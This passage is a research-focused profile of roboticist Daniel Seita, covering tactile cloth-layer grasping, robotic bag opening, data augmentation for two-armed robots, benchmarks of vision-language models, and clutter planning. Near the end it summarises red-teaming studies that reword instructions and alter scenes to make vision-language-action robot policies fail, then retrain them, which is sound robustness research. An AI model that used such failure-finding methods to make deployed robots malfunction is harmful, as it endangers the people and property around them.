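A robot that folds a cloth in half twice has to pick up two layers on the second fold. Seita writes that grasping the wrong number of layers was a common failure in earlier work, including his own smoothing project. The camera is little help during the grasp because the top layer and the gripper hide the layers underneath.

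Sashank Tirumala, Thomas Weng and Seita were equal first authors of a 2022 paper on getting a robot to grasp either one or two layers of cloth, as requested. The team put a touch sensor called ReSkin on one of the two fingertips of a Franka robot arm. ReSkin is a soft skin containing magnetic particles. Pressing on it moves the particles, and a circuit underneath measures the change in the magnetic field. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from these readings how many layers the fingers held, and the robot used it to adjust its grasp until it held the requested number.

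Over 180 physical trials, the method did better than methods without touch. It also carried over to unfamiliar cloth better than classifiers that used images, plausibly because a new color or pattern changes how a cloth looks more than how it feels. Weng described the project to Carnegie Mellon University as "an exploration of what we can do with this new sensor." The paper won the Best Paper Award at the ROMADO-SI workshop at the 2022 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), so this is the 2022 workshop award listed on Seita's curriculum vitae.

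### Opening a crumpled bag

Seita also continued to work with Goldberg's laboratory, which collaborated with Held's group and the Toyota Research Institute on two papers about bags. Lawrence Yunliang Chen and Baiyu Shi, both at Berkeley, are listed first on both papers, and Held and Goldberg are listed last. Seita is listed between the two pairs. He mentored Shi, who was then an undergraduate.

*AutoBag* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) started with a thin plastic shopping bag lying crumpled or on its side, whereas in Seita's 2021 trial most of the bag's opening had faced up at the start. The robot first had to find the rim and handles, which was hard because the plastic was shiny and translucent. To get training images without labeling them by hand, the researchers marked these parts of four bags with paint visible only under ultraviolet light. The robot moved a bag into a new position,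 and the camera photographed it under ordinary light and then under ultraviolet. The glowing areas in the second picture supplied the labels for the first. The researchers collected 2,000 labeled images this way and tested the robot on unpainted bags.

To open a bag, the two-armed robot shakes it out, presses its base against the table to flatten it, and flips it so the opening faces up. A program measures how large and how round the opening is. If it is too small or narrow, the robot reaches in with both grippers and pulls them apart, turning the bag between pulls. It then drops in two small spray bottles and lifts the bag by its handles.

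The robot lifted the bag with at least one bottle inside in 16 of 30 trials, and with both in 9. When the bag started out most crumpled, the robot succeeded in one of six attempts. It often ran out of its 15 permitted actions, and in other trials the bottles fell out during the lift or the gripper lost its hold on the bag.

Chen and colleagues had also tried leaving the bag on its side, lifting the top layer and inserting the bottles sideways. This worked in only one of six trials because the gripper either missed the plastic or caught both layers. The follow-up, *Bagging by Learning to Singulate Layers Using Interactive Perception* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023), made that approach work. A 1 mm difference in gripper height can determine whether the robot grasps no layer, one or two, and the right height changes with every wrinkle. The robot therefore grasps first and then checks how many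 layers it has. One gripper pins the far side of the bag while the other moves in a small triangle for about five seconds. If nothing moves with the gripper, it has missed. If the top moves and the bottom mostly stays, it has one layer, and if the whole bag moves, it has two. A network trained on 800 videos classifies the grasp. After a miss the robot tries again 1 mm lower, and after grasping two layers it tries 3 mm higher.

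The test used eight bags, four of them not used in training, with six trials per bag. A full success meant lifting the bag with six rubber ducks inside.

| Type of bag | New method | AutoBag |
|---|---|---|
| Thin plastic | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Thick plastic | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Drawstring | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Fabric handbag | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 32 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because AutoBag was meant for thin plastic and relies on air to inflate the bag, which fails with heavy fabric or mesh. The abstract gives a success rate of 67 to 81 percent, which matches the average share of ducks the robot inserted and kept in each unfamiliar bag. The robot fully succeeded in 4 of 6 trials, or 67 percent, with each of those bags. When the researchers skipped the repeated grasping and sent the gripper straight to the height measured by the depth camera,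 the robot succeeded in 4 of 48 trials, even though each bag started flat.

Without retraining, the same video network helped the robot pick up a single layer in 13 of 18 attempts on a folded cloth, a dress and a hat. A robot can therefore count layers without a touch sensor if it can move the material and watch. On the folded cloth, which had four layers, grasps of one, two and three layers looked alike. The camera method also assumes that the two sides of a bag do not cling together, but in new plastic bags they do.

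This paper made Seita a finalist in 2023 for the IROS award for Best Industrial Robotics Research for Applications, according to Robohub. The award went to a paper on additive manufacturing.

### The case for better representations, and the move to USC

In 2022 the organizers of Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading robotics conference, selected Seita for RSS Pioneers, their workshop for early-career researchers. From September 2022 to April 2023 he gave talks titled "Representations in Robot Manipulation" at 13 institutions. The first was at Carnegie Mellon, and USC was among the last. In the abstract for the Carnegie Mellon talk, published by the university's Robotics Institute, he argued that progress in manipulating ropes, fabrics, bags and liquids would require more work on representations.

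Seita made the full argument in his research statement of April 13, 2023. He uses "representation" to mean the form in which a learning system receives its observations and expresses its actions. The default is to feed a network raw images and have it output a low-level robot action. He argues that a better representation of either observations or actions can reduce the number of examples a robot needs, or improve the final result. He cites depth images and touch as input representations. His examples for outputs are tool flow, Goal-Conditioned Transporter Networks, and Berkeley projects in which robots whipped cables and flung garments. The Berkeley researchers described each motion as a curve with a few adjustable numbers, so the robot only had to learn those numbers.

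ToolFlowNet is good evidence for this view, because changing the form of the output improved results with the same demonstrations and nearly the same network. But its policies learned from at most 100 demonstrations, so the experiments do not show whether the choice of representation would matter as much for a robot trained on far more data.

For the next one to five years, Seita planned to remove ToolFlowNet's need for labeled points and to combine vision with touch, using vision for the overall plan and touch for quick corrections. Over five to ten years, he wanted robots to use sound, temperature and language as well. He had in mind applications in healthcare, including help with dressing and feeding, and in agriculture, including picking fruit.

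He started at USC that August. When USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, asked what had attracted him, he said the computer science department had long been strong in robotics and he wanted to build on that.

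## Founding a laboratory at USC, 2023 to 2026

At USC, Seita founded the Sensing, Learning, and Understanding for Robotic Manipulation (SLURM) Lab. He took the acronym from Slurm, software that schedules jobs on computing clusters. The lab's stated long-term goal is for robots to handle objects reliably in messy, real-world settings.

Seita was cautious about taking on doctoral students. In SLURM Lab's *Getting Involved* (2024), he planned to admit at most one for fall 2025. Undergraduates and master's students led some of the early papers. Students who led later papers include I-Chun Arthur Liu and Jason Chen, who work on two-armed robots; Enyu Zhao and Vedant Raval, who tested vision-language models; and Yiyang Ling and Karan Owalekar, who worked on reaching through clutter.

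Seita shares much of the supervision with other USC professors. Gaurav Sukhatme co-advised the work on two-armed robots, and Stefanos Nikolaidis co-advised the work on finding failures in robot policies. Yue Wang collaborated on benchmarks, Erdem Bıyık on planning, and Feifei Qian on legged robots in sand.

In his first semester, Seita taught CSCI 699, a research seminar on robot manipulation, and he repeated it in fall 2024. He taught the introductory robotics course, CSCI 545, in spring 2024 and fall 2025, and said he would post the lectures online. He lists a new course on robot manipulation, CSCI 645, as tentative for fall 2026 on his homepage. He was an area chair for the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) every year from 2024 to 2026.

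In January 2026 the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence invited him to its New Faculty Highlights program. That March he announced support from NVIDIA's Academic Grant Program and from the Honda Research Institute, which had worked with him on the bed-making robot at Berkeley.

### The argument over robot data

In 2023 Seita had argued mainly for better representations. By November 2025 he had put data at the center. Seita (2025), in *Data-Efficient Robot Learning for Manipulation in Complex Environments*, writes that collecting data on physical robots is expensive, slow and often dangerous. Even the largest shared datasets mostly show robots picking up rigid objects with nothing in the way. He therefore thinks robots will always need some source of data besides standard demonstrations, and he proposes three ways to get by with fewer of them:

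- Expand existing demonstrations with synthetic variations whose actions are still correct.
- Use the general knowledge in vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text and can answer questions about a picture.
- Collect data automatically, in simulation or with equipment that runs without a person guiding every motion.

The opposing view is that general models trained on enough data will make most of this unnecessary. It comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton argued that general methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on researchers' own insights. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) applies the phrase to robots. If this view is right, a technique for getting more out of 100 demonstrations will matter less each year as datasets grow. Seita's own group accepts part of the argument. *D-CODA* (Liu,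 Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits larger datasets and better hardware with great improvements in two-armed manipulation. By September 2026, researchers were also testing OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy, in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026).

Some large-scale work fits both views. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) attempts scale with videos of people going about their lives instead of robot demonstrations. The disagreement is sharper over cloth, dense clutter and other tasks with constant contact, where Seita expects physical data to remain too scarce. He doesn't estimate how much data would be enough, so his "always" is a forecast, which a company with thousands of robots in homes could prove wrong.

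### More training data for two arms

Bimanual manipulation, which uses two arms, needs many demonstrations because the policy has to control twice as many joints and coordinate the arms. The lab first addressed this with VoxAct-B (CoRL 2024), which divides the scene into small cubes and applies the idea behind Seita's Transporter Networks in three dimensions. In VoxAct-B, one arm steadies an object while the other acts on it.

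D-CODA (CoRL 2025) creates new training examples from existing demonstrations for robot policies that use images from a camera on each wrist. Policies that only copy demonstrations can drift off course, so D-CODA adds images from positions slightly off the demonstrated path, paired with actions that lead back toward it.

The images come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a picture. Liu and his coauthors trained it on pairs of moments from the same demonstration. Given both wrist images from one moment and each camera's movement between the two moments, it learned to produce both images from the other moment. The trained model can generate views from positions the cameras never occupied. It produces the left and right images together so that the object looks the same in both.

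To find the matching gripper position, the program calculates

E′ = C T C⁻¹ E,

where E is the recorded gripper pose, C is the camera pose and T is the chosen shift as seen from the camera. The product C T C⁻¹ expresses that shift in the robot's coordinates. The program then solves for the joint angles that put the gripper at E′, and if there are none it keeps the original example.

The shift depends on whether the grippers are touching something. If they are not, each arm gets its own random shift. If they are holding a ball between them, moving one gripper left and the other right would crush or drop it, so both arms get the same shift with no rotation. An optimizer searches for a shared shift that keeps the grippers away from the table and from each other.

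Liu and colleagues trained ACT policies on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with and without extra data. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of 25 trials. VISTA generates new views for an overhead camera but no new actions. Bimanual DMD uses a separate image model for each arm.

| Training data | Lift ball | Lift tray | Push box | Press two buttons | Straighten rope |
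|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations | 56.0 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 46.7 | 18.7 |
| 200 demonstrations | 48.0 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 | 26.7 |
| 100 plus Bimanual DMD | 50.7 | 13.3 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| 100 plus VISTA, with overhead camera | 61.3 | 2.6 | 76.0 | 1.3 | 26.7 |
| 100 plus D-CODA | 73.3 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 30.7 |

VISTA scored highest on the box-pushing task because the wrist cameras could hardly see the target area. D-CODA led on the button task by about three trials in 75. In the second row, which is the most relevant to the argument over data, doubling the demonstrations lowered the score on three of the five tasks. More of the same data did not reliably help this policy, though 200 demonstrations is a tiny number by the standards of people who expect scaling up data to work.

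On two physical UR5 arms, with about 32 demonstrations per task, D-CODA lifted a drawer in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 7 without extra data and none with VISTA. It lifted a ball in 17 trials, compared with 15 without extra data and 12 with VISTA. It pushed a block in all 20 trials, as did VISTA, although the paper's text describes D-CODA as better on all three tasks. The lab has since extended the approach to cameras that view the whole scene, in ROPA (ICRA 2026), and to video, in CRAFT (IROS 2026).

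### What vision-language models know about handling objects

Seita's second source of data is knowledge already stored in a model. GPT-Fabric (2024) used OpenAI's GPT models to direct a robot in smoothing and folding cloth. PhysBench (2025), led by Wei Chow and Jiageng Mao, tested how well vision-language models understand the physical world.

*ManipBench* (Zhao, Raval and colleagues, 2025) tests more narrowly whether a VLM can pick the exact points where a robot should act. Of its 12,617 multiple-choice questions, 9,180 come from the public robot-demonstration collections Bridge and DROID, 2,662 from photographs of fabric in the lab, and the rest from simulation. A typical question shows a scene with numbered points on the objects and a grid over the image. In the easier format, the model chooses among four complete plans, each with a grasping point and the squares where the motion starts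 and ends. In the harder format, it chooses the grasping point and then, separately, the final square, and must get both right.

The researchers tested 33 models in or before May 2025. The closed models were OpenAI's o1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and four versions of Google's Gemini between 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The 25 open models were versions of InternVL, Qwen-VL, GLM-4V, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest closed models and for human volunteers.

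| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, complete plans | 91.6 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 25.0 |
| DROID doors and drawers, complete plans | 90.9 | 80.5 | 99.0 | 25.0 |
| DROID pick-and-place, complete plans | 86.9 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 25.0 |
| Bridge, separate choices | 40.3 | 45.8 | 82.5 | 6.1 |
| DROID doors and drawers, separate choices | 36.2 | 38.4 | 94.0 | 6.3 |
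| DROID pick-and-place, separate choices | 45.3 | 54.2 | 63.5 | 8.4 |

The models could recognize a good plan much more often than they could assemble one. A robot usually has to assemble its own plan, so the lower half of the table better indicates how useful these models were.

To test whether the benchmark scores matched performance on a real robot, Zhao and colleagues had eight of the models choose points for a robot arm on seven new tasks, with three attempts at each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts, o1 in 15 and the weakest model, GLM-4V-9B, in 2. Across the eight models, the correlation between benchmark score and robot success was 0.889. The printed total for InternVL2.5-26B is 8 successes, but its individual scores add up to 11. This error does not affect which models ranked strongest and weakest.

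These results are for models from early 2025. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tests a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on robot manipulation in simulation and on physical robots.

### Deciding what a robot may touch

*IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025), an ICRA 2026 paper, uses a vision-language model to distinguish, as a person would, between objects a robot can push aside, such as a teddy bear, and objects it should steer around, such as a wine glass. A robot reaching into a full cupboard often has no path that avoids everything. Conventional planners treat every collision as forbidden, so they find no route or a very long one.

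GPT-4o receives a labeled picture of the scene and gives each object a cost from 0 to 10 for being touched. In one scene it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8. The robot may push objects that cost 5 or less. But a bear standing next to a glass is safe to push only in some directions, so the program imagines many slightly different pushes at each point on the bear's edge and checks what the bear would run into. This gives a safety score f between 0 and 1. The final cost of pushing at that point is

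M′ = αM + (1 − α)(10 − 10f),

where M is GPT-4o's cost and α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is 0.5, pushing the bear into empty space (f = 1) costs 1.5. Pushing it toward the glass, with f = 0.1, costs 6.

A standard search method, A*, then looks for the most efficient sequence of moves, rotations and pushes that reaches the target. After each push in a candidate plan, it records the object's new position, so later steps can go through the gap.

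In 20 simulated scenes, a trial succeeded if the robot reached the target without making too much contact or moving a fragile object 10 cm or more. IMPACT succeeded in 73.75 percent of trials, compared with 15.75 percent for the same planner when it had to avoid all contact. LAPP, an earlier method that takes written instructions about what the robot may touch, succeeded in 25 percent.

The VLM accounted for less than half of that gain. With every object's cost set to zero, the planner succeeded in 65 percent of trials, so the costs GPT-4o assigned added about nine points. Leaving out the direction of the push had a larger effect, lowering success to 57.5 percent. To count as a success, a trial also had to keep the total GPT-4o cost of the objects touched under a limit, which favors a planner designed to keep that total low.

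On a physical arm, IMPACT succeeded in 61 percent of trials. LAPP succeeded in 49 percent with objects from its training images and 40 percent with new ones. The robot planned once and then moved without looking again, so it could not react when its arm caught on a toy.

### Hands, sand and automatic data collection

For the third approach, Seita points to robots that learn in simulation or gather their own data. One group of papers concerns multi-fingered hands. The lab trained a hand in simulation to isolate and pull out one object from a tightly packed group, and the policy then worked on real hardware. Other projects had a four-fingered hand pick up several objects one after another, or push and pull things without grasping them. The lab has also built its own hand, which captures images and senses touch, force and heat.

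Seita, Qian and the student Haodi Hu studied how a legged robot on a sandy slope can move rocks by setting off small avalanches with its legs. Simulations of sand are unreliable, so they built a frame that copies the robot's leg motions and can collect real data unattended, with no risk to the robot. They used these data to train one model of how the sand and rocks move and another of how the robot moves, and planned the robot's steps with both models.

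### Finding the words that make a robot fail

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It can be surprisingly sensitive to wording. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that could follow the instruction "push coke can" but missed the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container." Red-teaming means looking for such failures before users run into them.

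Their method, Q-DIG, keeps the best rewording found so far in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or needless adverbs. GPT-4o looks at the scene and rewrites a stored instruction in another style. The VLA tries the new version several times in simulation, and the program scores it as

J = p(1 − p),

where p is the share of successful attempts. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the robot always fails, because an instruction that never works may no longer describe the task. A higher-scoring rewording replaces the old one in its style and becomes material for further rewrites.

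The researchers then paired the rewordings with existing demonstrations and retrained the VLA, which required no new robot data. They compared Q-DIG with Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which also searches for failures but without set styles, and with asking a language model to rephrase the instruction. The table gives the average success percentage on ten simulated tasks, using the original instruction and six rewordings the VLA had not seen, two from each method.

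| VLA | Before | Simple rephrasing | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π0.5 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

Training on varied instructions usually helps, but Q-DIG is clearly the best source of them for only one of the three models. In a second simulator, simple rephrasing did best, raising OpenVLA-OFT from 37.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 52.2 for Q-DIG. The robustness is also fairly narrow, since training OpenVLA-OFT on Q-DIG's wordings raised it from 63.9 to 88.9 percent on new Q-DIG wordings but only from 66.2 to 66.9 on ERT's. Q-DIG has a clearer advantage in realism, as 40 people ranked its instructions the most human-like of the three methods. On a physical robot, retraining raised success from 0 to 7 out of 10 with one unseen wording and from 8 to 9 with another.

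In an October 2026 follow-up, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and searched for difficult scenes by changing the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colors. The VLA tried each scene four times, and the researchers retrained it on its successes. On difficult scenes held back for testing, π0.5 improved from 38 to 82 percent, while its score on the original tasks fell from 98.4 to 95.6 percent. An older model, π0-FAST, gained only about one point on such scenes and lost seven on the original tasks. For π0.5, at least, this is the kind of automatic data collection Seita argues for, since the robot policy itself produced the extra training examples.

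### International students and e-mail

Seita also writes on his homepage that he fully supports people from anywhere in the world coming to American universities, which he considers necessary for building the best team. He sees the international character of robotics and AI as one of the best things about the field. He tries not to confuse the views of a country's leaders with those of its citizens. He says he is not afraid to criticize the US government if it puts up roadblocks, and that students from abroad can expect to have him "as an ally." He also offers to help with recommendation letters for permanent residency.

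Seita advises students who e-mail him to skip "Esteemed Professor" and write "Hi Daniel," followed by a message meant for him. He finds that more respectful than a formal letter that could have gone to many professors, though he warns students to use the title with professors who want it.
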